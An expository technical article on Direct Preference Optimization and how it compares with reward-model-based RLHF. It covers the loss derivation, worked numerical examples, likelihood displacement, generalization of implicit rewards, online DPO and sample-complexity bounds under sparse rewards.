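DPO learns from human comparisons with the same loss as a reward model, but calculates each response's score from the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give it. Fitting the scores therefore also trains the policy, so no reinforcement learning is needed afterwards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived this score in *Direct Preference Optimization* from the objective that DPO shares with RLHF using PPO.

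### From the objective to the loss

The derivation starts with the policy that would be best if the reward were known. For a single prompt, putting the reward inside the logarithm turns the shared objective into

$$J=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log q(y)\big],\qquad q(y)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $q(y)$ is the reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. It doesn't add up to 1 over all responses, so it isn't a probability distribution, but dividing it by its sum makes it one:

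$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective is then $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. Only the first term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Nobody can calculate $\pi^*$ this way for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

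$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, so this term cancels:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

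The earlier example of two equally likely responses with scores 1 and 0 shows the cancellation. With $\beta=1$, the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Dividing each probability by 0.5 and then taking the logarithm gives 0.38 and −0.62. Both values are below the original scores by the same amount, $\log Z(x) = 0.62$, so the difference between them is still 1.

DPO replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, and adjusts it until the formula predicts the labellers' choices. The score that a response gets in this way is its implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

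$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Rafailov and colleagues prove that for any reward function, there is a policy whose implicit reward produces the same preferences and the same best policy. The substitution therefore loses nothing in principle, although a real network may be unable to represent that policy.

### One pair in numbers

Suppose the log-probabilities of the two replies to the late-order customer are as follows partway through training, and $\beta=0.1$.

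| | Apology (preferred) | Shrug (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −42 | −38 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −40 | −39 |
| Log-ratio | 2 | −1 |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The implicit rewards differ by 0.3, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the apology is $\sigma(0.3)=0.57$ and the loss is 0.55. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference model were identical, the loss was 0.69.

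The policy is still 2.7 times as likely to write the shrug as the apology, but the reference model was 55 times as likely to, and that change lowers the DPO loss. To predict a 73% preference for the apology, the two log-ratios would have to differ by 10, shifting the odds between the replies by a factor of about 22,000. With $\beta=1$, a factor of 2.7 would be enough. A smaller $\beta$ therefore moves the policy further from the reference model for the same set of labels.

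The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The terms in brackets raise the preferred response's probability and lower the rejected one's. The sigmoid in front gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly, as in reward-model training. This weight is 0.5 for every pair at the start and 0.43 for the pair in the table. When Rafailov and colleagues removed it, training could make the language model degenerate.

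However, the weight never reaches zero. If each pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, even when the choice between the two responses was close. A reward model can overfit in the same way, but PPO still applies a KL penalty afterwards, whereas overfitting in DPO changes the policy directly. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a DPO variant, instead trains the difference between the log-ratios towards a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 when $\beta=0.1$.

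### What DPO drops and what it keeps

DPO doesn't need a separate reward model, a critic, rollouts, advantage estimates or clipping. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert writes the whole loss in four lines of code. Developers still need comparisons, a value for $\beta$ and the reference model's probabilities. Those probabilities never change for a fixed dataset, so developers can calculate them once and store them.

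Ordinary DPO has no rollouts, so it can use only prompts with comparisons, whereas PPO can train on prompts that nobody has labelled, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. Lambert points out that the dataset and $\beta$ together determine how far DPO's solution lies from the reference model. PPO measures that distance on new responses throughout training, and some implementations adjust the penalty on it as training proceeds.

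The standard DPO procedure also assumes that the compared responses came from the reference model. Public datasets often contain responses from other models. When the model that generated them isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the preferred responses and use the result as the reference model. This reduces the mismatch but also affects how the probabilities of those responses change during DPO.

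### What the policy has to learn at each token

A reward model can score a response after it is complete, but a policy generates the first token before the rest exists, so its first-token probabilities must already reflect what is likely to follow. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) works out what this requires of a policy trained with DPO.

For a reward $R$ at the end of the response, define the soft value of a partial response as

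$$V^*(x,y_{<t})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\beta}\mid x,\,y_{<t}\big]$$

PPO's critic predicts the average reward over the current policy's continuations. The soft value uses the reference model's continuations instead, and the exponential gives extra weight to those with high rewards. Before the first token, it equals $\beta\log Z(x)$. The best policy then satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=r_t+V^*_{t+1}-V^*_t$$

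where $r_t$ is zero for every token before the last and the value after the last token counts as zero. The right-hand side has the same form as the one-step prediction error that PPO calculates from its critic. The policy therefore has to represent, in its own token probabilities, the kind of information that PPO keeps in a separate network.

Suppose replies to the customer have only two tokens. The first is "So" or "Well", and the second is "sorry" or "whatever". The reward is 1 if the second token is "sorry" and 0 otherwise. The reference model picks each opening half the time, but it follows "So" with "sorry" 80% of the time and "Well" with "sorry" 20%. With $\beta=1$, the results are as follows.

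| Reply | Reward | Reference probability | Best policy's probability | Implicit reward, first token | Implicit reward, second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So sorry | 1 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| So whatever | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.24 | −0.86 |
| Well sorry | 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.32 | 0.70 |
| Well whatever | 0 | 0.40 | 0.22 | −0.32 | −0.30 |

The best policy opens with "So" 64% of the time instead of 50%, even though the reward doesn't depend on the first token. "So" has a higher soft value than "Well" (0.86 versus 0.30) only because the reference model is more likely to write "sorry" after it. If "sorry" were equally likely after both, the first token's probabilities wouldn't change. The two implicit rewards in each row still add up correctly. They total 0.38 for each reply with "sorry" and −0.62 for each reply without it, a difference of 1.

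A reward model for this task only has to learn that "sorry" is good. DPO's policy has to learn that and also adjust its openings to the reference model's tendencies. Shi and colleagues use this kind of distortion in their proof that DPO can need more comparisons when the reward depends on few features. It is less clear how much harder this makes learning in a real network, since the policy starts as a copy of the reference model and already shares its tendencies.

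The same analysis suggests that DPO can assign credit to individual tokens without a critic. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit summarization data and examined the implicit reward of each token. One post described a $38,000 offer for an entry-level job. When they changed the summary to say $250,000 and a management position, the implicit reward dropped at the incorrect words and stayed about the same elsewhere. They describe this evidence as qualitative and call for larger tests. DPO gives every token in a response the same weight during training, so the model has to learn any token-level credit from many comparisons.

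If the policy's log-probabilities contain this information, searching for responses with high probability should also find better ones. Beam search does this by keeping the most likely partial responses at each step. Keeping five improved the summaries' win rate by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which Rafailov and colleagues interpret as reward over-optimization.

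### When both responses lose probability

In the numerical example, suppose the policy's log-probabilities had been −45 for the apology and −44 for the shrug. The log-ratios would be −3 and −6, which still differ by 3, so the loss would again be 0.55. But the apology would be 20 times less likely than under the reference model. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, so training can lower the loss while making the preferred responses less likely.

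Some decline is to be expected. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

This is negative whenever the two models differ. A reference model fine-tuned on the preferred responses tends to write them, so their average log-probability has to fall. On the Reddit data, Rafailov and colleagues saw the implicit rewards of both the preferred and rejected responses fall after such fine-tuning. Without it, the implicit rewards of the preferred responses stayed above zero.

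The lost probability goes to other responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this effect likelihood displacement. They consider it benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. They trained three models with DPO, and each run used a single prompt that asked for agreement or disagreement in one token. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

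| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Preferred token's probability | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

The third case is harmless because the probability went to other spellings of the same word. In the other cases, the two tokens had similar meanings, and some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

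This happens because each token in the vocabulary has a vector, and DPO raises the probability of tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose vectors have two coordinates, for how affirmative and how emphatic a word is, with "No" at (−1, 0.5), "Never" at (−1, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is (0, −0.5). The negative meaning they share cancels out, so the update favours less emphatic words. "Yes" is the least emphatic of the three, so it gains the most.

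For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score from the network's internal vectors. The score is $H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$, where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of those vectors over the preferred and the rejected response. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The preferred responses' log-probability rose when scores were low, and with higher scores it fell by increasing amounts. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the effect.

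Displacement can partly undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses per unsafe prompt, then trained them with DPO to prefer refusals. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. After training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Results on held-out prompts were similar.

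Adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly raises the preferred response's probability, prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further, and keeping up to 15% worked about as well. DPO did better without at least 85% of these comparisons, so the size of a preference dataset can be a poor predictor of how much DPO will learn from it. But this dataset was unusually repetitive. DPO has often improved general instruction following, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement is often benign in that setting.

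### How well implicit rewards generalize

An implicit reward can also rank responses, like an ordinary reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares it with an explicit reward model, which uses a scalar head. Both started from the same language model and were trained on the same comparisons with the same loss, so they differed only in how they calculated the score.

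A small controlled test used comparisons to train explicit and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement. Both kinds learned to rank the training responses perfectly, with four ways of agreeing and four of disagreeing. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models ranked almost every paraphrase the wrong way round.

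The larger tests used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on one of two datasets: UltraFeedback (general chat) or RewardMATH (maths solutions). The table shows the percentage of pairs that each kind of reward model ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
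| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | Maths, same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths, different dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit models were much better at recognizing familiar content when it was reworded. An update to the scalar head changes the scores of all responses with similar internal vectors, and those vectors largely reflect meaning. An implicit reward instead depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. If training makes "sorry" more likely at some point in a reply, "apologies" can become less likely there, which lowers the implicit reward of an equally good reply. Razin and colleagues prove that in an extreme case, with one-token responses and fixed internal vectors, an implicit reward model stays at 50% accuracy on tokens it hasn't trained on.

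They also tested whether implicit reward models do worse because they have to learn to generate good responses, which may be harder than recognizing them. The task was to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly and the explicit ones 98.0%. The implicit models couldn't generate a single correct route, so learning to recognize good answers evidently didn't require learning to generate them.

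The 10.6-point lead on chat suggests that an explicit reward model can get more from the same comparisons. PPO needs this because its reward model has to score new responses, which often express familiar content in different words. However, the test measured how well models rank responses, while DPO's policy only has to write them. After training on chat, the implicit models also led on maths and code, for reasons not yet explained, so implicit rewards aren't worse in every setting. Razin and colleagues don't test a remedy, but one option is to train an explicit reward model and have it label pairs for DPO.

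### Online DPO

Online DPO uses the same loss, but repeatedly samples pairs of responses from the current policy, has them labelled, and trains on them. The reference model usually stays fixed.

People rarely do this labelling, because it would cost too much. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes *Online AI Feedback*, which uses another language model to choose the better response. Other versions use a reward model, as *AlphaDPO* (2024) notes. A team that runs five rounds on 10,000 prompts, with one pair per prompt in each round, needs 100,000 rollouts and 50,000 labels. That is five times as many labels as ordinary DPO would use with one pair per prompt. If a reward model supplies the labels, the team can train that model on the original 10,000 human comparisons and collect no more.

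| Method | Rollouts during training | New human comparisons during training | Separate judge or reward model | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | None | No | No |
| Online DPO, human labels | Two per pair | One per pair | No | No |
| Online DPO, automatic labels | Two per pair | None | Yes | No |
| PPO | One per score | None | Yes | Yes |

Online DPO therefore needs more rollouts than offline DPO, and either more labels or a separate scoring model, but it still doesn't need a critic.

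The performance of online DPO depends partly on which pairs the policy generates. Shi and colleagues analyse a sampler that draws some pairs from the current policy and builds the others from two modified versions of it, one moved further from the reference model and one moved closer. With this sampler, minimizing the online DPO loss approximates maximizing the shared objective, provided the implicit rewards are already close to the true ones. When the implicit rewards are far off, or the true rewards are large, the approximation can become inaccurate and training may even diverge. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) also argues that DPO-style losses are poorly suited to online training, and proposes training on an AI judge's scores instead of its choices.

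Fresh pairs don't prevent likelihood displacement either. The refusal experiments used pairs that the models had just written, and most of these were two versions of the same refusal. As online training makes a policy more consistent, its two responses to a prompt will probably become more alike, so developers may have to filter the new pairs or sample more varied ones.

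## How many human comparisons each method needs when few features matter

In the earlier example, labellers care about only two of the 1,000 features that describe replies to the customer with the late order. There are 499,500 possible pairs of features, so 19 perfectly informative yes-or-no answers could identify the right pair. Real comparisons are noisy and less well chosen, but finding two important features should still take far fewer of them than estimating 1,000 weights. The theoretical case for RLHF over DPO under feature-sparse rewards is that a reward model can be learned from fewer comparisons by using this sparsity, while DPO's policy can't.

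### Learning a reward with few nonzero weights

*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) studies the reward model on its own. Its theory keeps the language model fixed and trains only the scalar head. Each response therefore has $d$ known features $h(x,y)$, and training only has to estimate the $d$ weights $w$ in the score $w\cdot h(x,y)$.

They measure how well the learned weights $\hat w$ reproduce the true score gaps on the pairs in the dataset. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the features of the two responses in pair $i$, the error is

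$$E=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[(\hat w-w^*)\cdot\Delta_i\big]^2$$

where $w^*$ stands for the true weights. If two responses truly differ by 1 point and the learned scores differ by 0.6, that pair contributes 0.16 to the sum.

A learner that fits all $d$ weights by minimizing the ordinary comparison loss has an error of order $d/n$, because each extra weight adds roughly the same amount of error. Without further assumptions, no other learner can do better than this order. But if only $k$ of the true weights are nonzero, Yao and colleagues prove that the best achievable error is of order

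$$\frac{k\log(d/k)}{n}$$

The logarithm comes from having to learn which features matter. The logarithm of the number of ways to choose $k$ features from $d$ is roughly $k\log(d/k)$, and one comparison provides at most one bit of information. With $d=1{,}000$ and $k=2$, the numerator is about 12 instead of 1,000, so reaching the same error takes about 1/80 as many comparisons if the constants in the two formulas are equal.

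### Two ways to find the features

Exhaustive search can reach this rate. The learner fits weights to each possible set of $k$ features separately and keeps the set that best explains the comparisons. With 4,096 features and $k=10$, there are about $3.6\times10^{29}$ sets to try, and the learner must also know $k$ in advance. The search is therefore impractical, though it shows what is possible in principle.

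The practical alternative is an $\ell_1$ penalty, which adds the total size of the weights to the loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log\sigma(w\cdot\Delta_i)+\gamma\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|$$

where $\Delta_i$ is now the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's. Moving a weight away from zero costs $\gamma$ per unit, however small the move. If $\gamma=0.018$, a feature that would lower the comparison loss by only 0.010 per unit of weight stays at exactly zero, while one that would lower it by 0.030 gets a nonzero weight. This loss is convex, so ordinary software can minimize it, and the learner doesn't need to know $k$.

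The penalty has to be strong enough to exclude irrelevant features that match the labels by chance. With $n$ comparisons, the chance correlation for a single feature is about $1/\sqrt n$. The largest among $d$ irrelevant features is only about $\sqrt{\log d}$ times bigger, or 2.9 times with 4,096 features. The number of comparisons a sparse learner needs therefore grows with $\log d$ instead of $d$, and the penalty should shrink as $1/\sqrt n$ when the dataset grows.

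Yao and colleagues prove two upper bounds on this estimator's error. The slower bound, $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, holds without any assumption about how the features overlap. The faster bound, $k\log d/n$, almost matches exhaustive search, but it holds only if the compared responses differ enough along every direction that mainly involves a few features. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons under the slower bound and twice as many under the faster one.

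### What the penalty does for real reward models

In simulations with 100 features, the penalty helped most when few features mattered and when there were few comparisons. Yao and colleagues then tried it on language models, using two preference datasets, SHP and rm-static. The rm-static dataset has about 76,000 human comparisons.

When only the scalar head was trained and the rest of the network was frozen, the penalty raised the test accuracy of a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B by at least 3%, with $\gamma=0.5/\sqrt n$ set in advance rather than tuned. When the whole network was trained and only the head was penalized, the gain was 0.9% for both Llama-3.2-1B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. The 0.9% is the peak of a curve fitted to results at many penalty strengths, so it may slightly overstate the gain.

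The gain is probably smaller in ordinary reward-model training, which updates the features along with the head and can adapt them to the task. The theory takes the features as given, but sparsity depends on which features are used. If two features always mattered equally, a network could replace them with their sum and halve the number of nonzero weights without changing any score. It could also mix one important feature into hundreds of others.

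The frozen experiments also show how many features the penalized heads used.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Share of nonzero weights | Out of 2,048 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| rm-static | 800 | 4.5% | about 92 |
| rm-static | 3,200 | 7.5% | about 154 |
| SHP | 800 | 4.2% | about 86 |
| SHP | 3,200 | 7.2% | about 147 |

Shi and colleagues cite these percentages as evidence that real preferences are sparse, but the evidence is weak because the $\ell_1$ penalty sets weights to zero whether or not the true weights are zero. The share of features with nonzero weights also rises with the number of comparisons. Going from 800 to 3,200 comparisons halves $\gamma$ from 0.018 to 0.009, so features that were too weak to overcome the penalty start to get nonzero weights. A larger dataset might well push the share above 7.5%. The better accuracy does suggest that a modest number of features carries most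 of the usable information when comparisons are scarce.

### When RLHF and DPO learn equally well

These results compare one way of training a reward model with another, and Yao and colleagues leave the extension to DPO for future work. Earlier theory had compared RLHF with DPO, but without sparsity. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, assume a reward that is linear in $d_R$ features and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in $d_P$ features, up to normalization. They bound how far each method's policy falls short of the highest possible true reward:

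$$\text{RLHF: }\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: }\frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

Both bounds also have a term for the reward that any policy gives up by staying close to the reference model. To put the methods on a common scale, Nika and colleagues set $\beta$ to about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ for DPO, which turns its bound into $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. DPO then needs four times as many comparisons as RLHF if its policy has four times as many features as the reward model, and neither method has an advantage if the feature counts are equal. With a fixed $\beta$, DPO's bound shrinks faster than RLHF's as $n$ grows. If both models have $d$ features, DPO's bound becomes smaller once $n$ exceeds $d/\beta^2$, which is about 410,000 comparisons for $d=4{,}096$ and $\beta=0.1$.

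RLHF's advantage therefore depends on the models' relative size, because the proof requires the policy's features to express everything the reward model's features can. Shi and colleagues ask whether RLHF can still need fewer comparisons when the reward model and the policy have the same $d$ features and both can represent the truth exactly.

RLHF can't learn from fewer comparisons than DPO if the model chooses a whole response in one step. Omitting the prompt, the policy then has the form $\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{w\cdot h(y)}$. Its implicit reward is $\beta\,w\cdot h(y)$ minus a constant, which cancels when DPO compares two responses. DPO's loss therefore equals that of a linear reward model with the score $\beta\,w\cdot h(y)$. Both methods learn the same weights from any dataset, and an $\ell_1$ penalty would help both equally.

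### A two-token task that separates the methods

When the policy generates a response one token at a time, its probabilities for the second token must add up to 1 after each possible first token, so it divides by a different sum for each one. These sums no longer cancel when two responses start with different tokens. The comparison then depends on the soft value, which measures how much reward the reference model's likely continuations earn after a given first token.

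Shi and colleagues build a task with two tokens, $a$ and $b$, to show what this can do to a sparse reward. The true reward is

$$r^*(a,b)=\beta\,r_{\text{sparse}}\cdot h(a)+\beta\,h_1(a,b)$$

Here $h(a)$ holds the first token's $d$ features, and $r_{\text{sparse}}$ has only $k$ nonzero weights. The other term uses one feature of both tokens together, $h_1(a,b)$. A reward model can represent the full reward with $k+1$ nonzero weights.

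They then design that single feature so that it depends on many features of the first token:

$$h_1(a,b)=h_1(b)+r_{\text{dense}}\cdot h(a)$$

where $r_{\text{dense}}$ can have $d$ nonzero weights. The reference model draws the second token from the same distribution whatever the first token was. The soft value of a first token is then

$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{h_1(a,b)}\big]=\beta\,r_{\text{dense}}\cdot h(a)+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{h_1(b)}\big]$$

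The last term is the same for every first token, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The best policy adds the soft value to the first token's own reward, so its first-token weights are $r_{\text{sparse}}+r_{\text{dense}}$.

A version with four features shows the difference. Suppose $\beta=1$, and the features record whether an opening word is apologetic, formal, long or upbeat.

| Feature of the first token | Reward model's weight | DPO policy's weight |
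|---|---|---|
| Apologetic | 1 | 1.2 |
| Formal | 0 | −0.5 |
| Long | 0 | 0.3 |
| Upbeat | 0 | 0.4 |

An apologetic opening has a first-token reward of 1 whether it is formal or upbeat. But the soft value is 0.9 higher after the upbeat opening, so the best policy raises the odds of the upbeat opening over the formal one by a factor of $e^{0.9}\approx2.5$. The reward model needs one nonzero weight for the first token, and DPO's policy needs four.

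A policy trained with RLHF needs the same four weights, since both methods aim for the same best policy. But it learns the extra ones during reinforcement learning, from the reward model and its own rollouts. DPO has no reinforcement learning stage, so it has to learn them from human comparisons. In principle, then, a reward model lets a team use rollouts in place of some human comparisons.

### The size of the gap

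Shi and colleagues apply Yao and colleagues' results to the two-token task and get the following bounds on the error in the score gaps.

| Learner | Bound on the error | Practical to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, exhaustive search | At most of order $k\log d/n$ | No |
| Reward model, $\ell_1$ penalty | At most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | Yes |
| DPO, ordinary loss | At most of order $d/n$ | Yes |
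| DPO, any estimator | At least of order $d/n$ for very large $n$ | – |

The error scales as $k\log d/n$ for a reward model and $d/n$ for DPO. If the constants are equal, DPO needs $d/(k\log d)$ times as many comparisons to reach the same error. The table below shows this ratio for 4,096 features, with the sharper $k\log(d/k)$ for comparison.

| Features that matter | $k\log d$ | DPO needs, times more | $k\log(d/k)$ | DPO needs, times more |
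|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.2%) | 83 | 49 | 60 | 68 |
| 172 (4.2%) | 1,431 | 2.9 | 545 | 7.5 |
| 205 (5%) | 1,705 | 2.4 | 614 | 6.7 |
| 307 (7.5%) | 2,554 | 1.6 | 795 | 5.1 |

With ten relevant features, DPO would need about 490,000 comparisons to match a reward model trained on 10,000. If 5% of the features matter, which is within the range of the penalized Llama heads, DPO would need about 24,000 by the looser formula and 67,000 by the sharper one. The reward model's largest advantages therefore occur with rewards much sparser than any found in these experiments. By the looser formula, its advantage disappears when about 12% of the features matter.

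Even these ratios are rough, because the constants may not be equal. In a simple case where Yao and colleagues give numerical values, the constant in the bound for exhaustive search is about 1,300. Proofs often produce constants much larger than the real ones, so the bounds are more useful for estimating how the error scales than for deciding how many labels to buy.

The ratios may also overstate the number of features that matter to DPO. Yao and colleagues note that their lower bound depends on the number of independent directions in which the compared responses differ, which can be smaller than $d$. Shi and colleagues assume that responses vary about equally in all $d$ directions. Real language-model features probably overlap a good deal, which would leave a dense learner with fewer than 4,096 quantities to estimate.

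### What the proof requires

To simplify the task, the proof gives both learners the correct weight for the second-token feature, leaving only the first token's weights unknown. It also uses a dataset in which every response repeats one token, so labellers compare $aa$ with $a'a'$ but never $ab$ with $a'b'$. These choices reduce the two-token task to a one-token problem, to which Yao and colleagues' results apply. Shi and colleagues say that their theorems don't directly extend to three or more tokens, although the soft value also mixes the reward with the reference model's probabilities in longer responses.

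The lower bound for DPO holds only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2\log d$, which is about 140 million comparisons for 4,096 features. InstructGPT's rankings yielded at most 1.2 million pairs. At 140 million comparisons, $d/n$ is about 0.00003, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.005 points in a score gap. The guarantee that DPO does worse therefore applies only where its error would already be negligible. DPO's error probably grows with $d$ in smaller datasets too, as it usually does for ordinary estimators, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

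Because of this requirement, the bounds as stated prove a gap between DPO and reward learning by exhaustive search, but not between DPO and any reward-learning method that a team could actually run. The practical estimator's slow $\ell_1$ bound is smaller than $d/n$ only when $n$ is below $d^2/(k\log d)$, or about 200,000 comparisons for $k=10$. DPO's lower bound applies only from 140 million comparisons. The two ranges never overlap, whatever the values of $d$ and $k$.

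A closer reading of Yao and colleagues' theorems suggests this can be repaired. Their slow bound includes a factor that Shi and colleagues leave out, which is the typical size of the feature differences. In the two-token task that factor is about $1/\sqrt d$, so keeping it makes the bound 64 times smaller for 4,096 features. With $k=10$, the penalized reward model then has a provable advantage between about 140 million and 830 million comparisons. The advantage is at most a factor of 2.4 in the error, and at 5% sparsity no number of comparisons gives a provable advantage.

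The fast bound would give a much larger gap, but the task as it stands doesn't meet its condition. Yao and colleagues require the average squared difference between responses to be at least 1/2 along every direction that mainly involves a few features. Shi and colleagues assume that it is of order $1/d$ in every direction, because responses with features of limited total size can't differ much in thousands of directions at once. Multiplying all the features by about $\sqrt d$ and dividing the weights by the same number would raise the differences to the required size and leave every reward unchanged. The fast bound should then apply, with a gap about as large as for exhaustive search. Neither paper makes this argument, so this extension is likely but unproven.

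### From better scores to a better policy

A more accurate reward is useful only if it leads to a better policy, so Shi and colleagues also bound how far each policy falls short of the best one on the shared objective, including the KL penalty. The shortfall is at most of order $\sqrt{k\,d\log d/n}$ for RLHF with exhaustive search. For DPO, it is at least of order $d^2/n$, again for $n$ above $d^2\log d$.

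These formulas separate the methods less clearly than the formulas for score gaps. DPO's lower bound shrinks faster than RLHF's upper bound as $n$ grows. For $k=10$, DPO's lower bound falls below RLHF's upper bound beyond about 830 million comparisons, and the bounds no longer show which policy is better. With the $\ell_1$ penalty, the stated bounds never show which policy is better.

The lower bound also uses a vocabulary that is unusually unfavourable to DPO. In the proof, almost half the tokens have features that point in the direction of DPO's estimation error, and almost half have features that point the opposite way, so DPO favours one half over the other for no good reason. This vocabulary is chosen after DPO has made its errors, so the bound shows how harmful they could be in the worst case. The same errors could be much less harmful with a vocabulary fixed in advance.

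RLHF's bound assumes that the reinforcement learning stage finds the best policy for the learned reward. The analysis doesn't model PPO updates, a limited supply of rollouts or a critic, so the theorem would be the same for RLOO, GRPO or any other method that optimized the reward perfectly.

### Giving DPO the same information

The lower bound of $d/n$ on the error of any estimator for DPO applies only to estimators that know nothing about $r_{\text{dense}}$. The reward model in the same task is given $r_{\text{dense}}$.

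The score gaps in the proof make this visible. For two repeated-token responses whose first tokens differ by $\Delta$ in their features, the true gap is

$$\beta\,(r_{\text{sparse}}+r_{\text{dense}}+e_1)\cdot\Delta$$

where $e_1$ has a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere. The two learners predict

$$\text{reward model: }\beta\,(w+r_{\text{dense}}+e_1)\cdot\Delta\qquad\quad\text{DPO: }\beta\,(w+e_1)\cdot\Delta$$

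and each has to find its own $w$. The reward model's formula already contains $r_{\text{dense}}$, because the second-token feature does. The whole reward is therefore not sparse in the first token's features. It looks sparse to the reward model because someone has packed all the dense dependence into one ready-made feature with a known weight.

Ordinary training would not use this advantage. If both learners only minimize the comparison loss, DPO's weights equal the reward model's weights plus $r_{\text{dense}}$, and the two predict the same gaps. The difference appears only when the reward model is trained to find a $w$ with few nonzero entries. This restriction suits the reward model, whose correct weights are $r_{\text{sparse}}$, but fails for DPO because its correct weights, $r_{\text{sparse}}+r_{\text{dense}}$, are not sparse.

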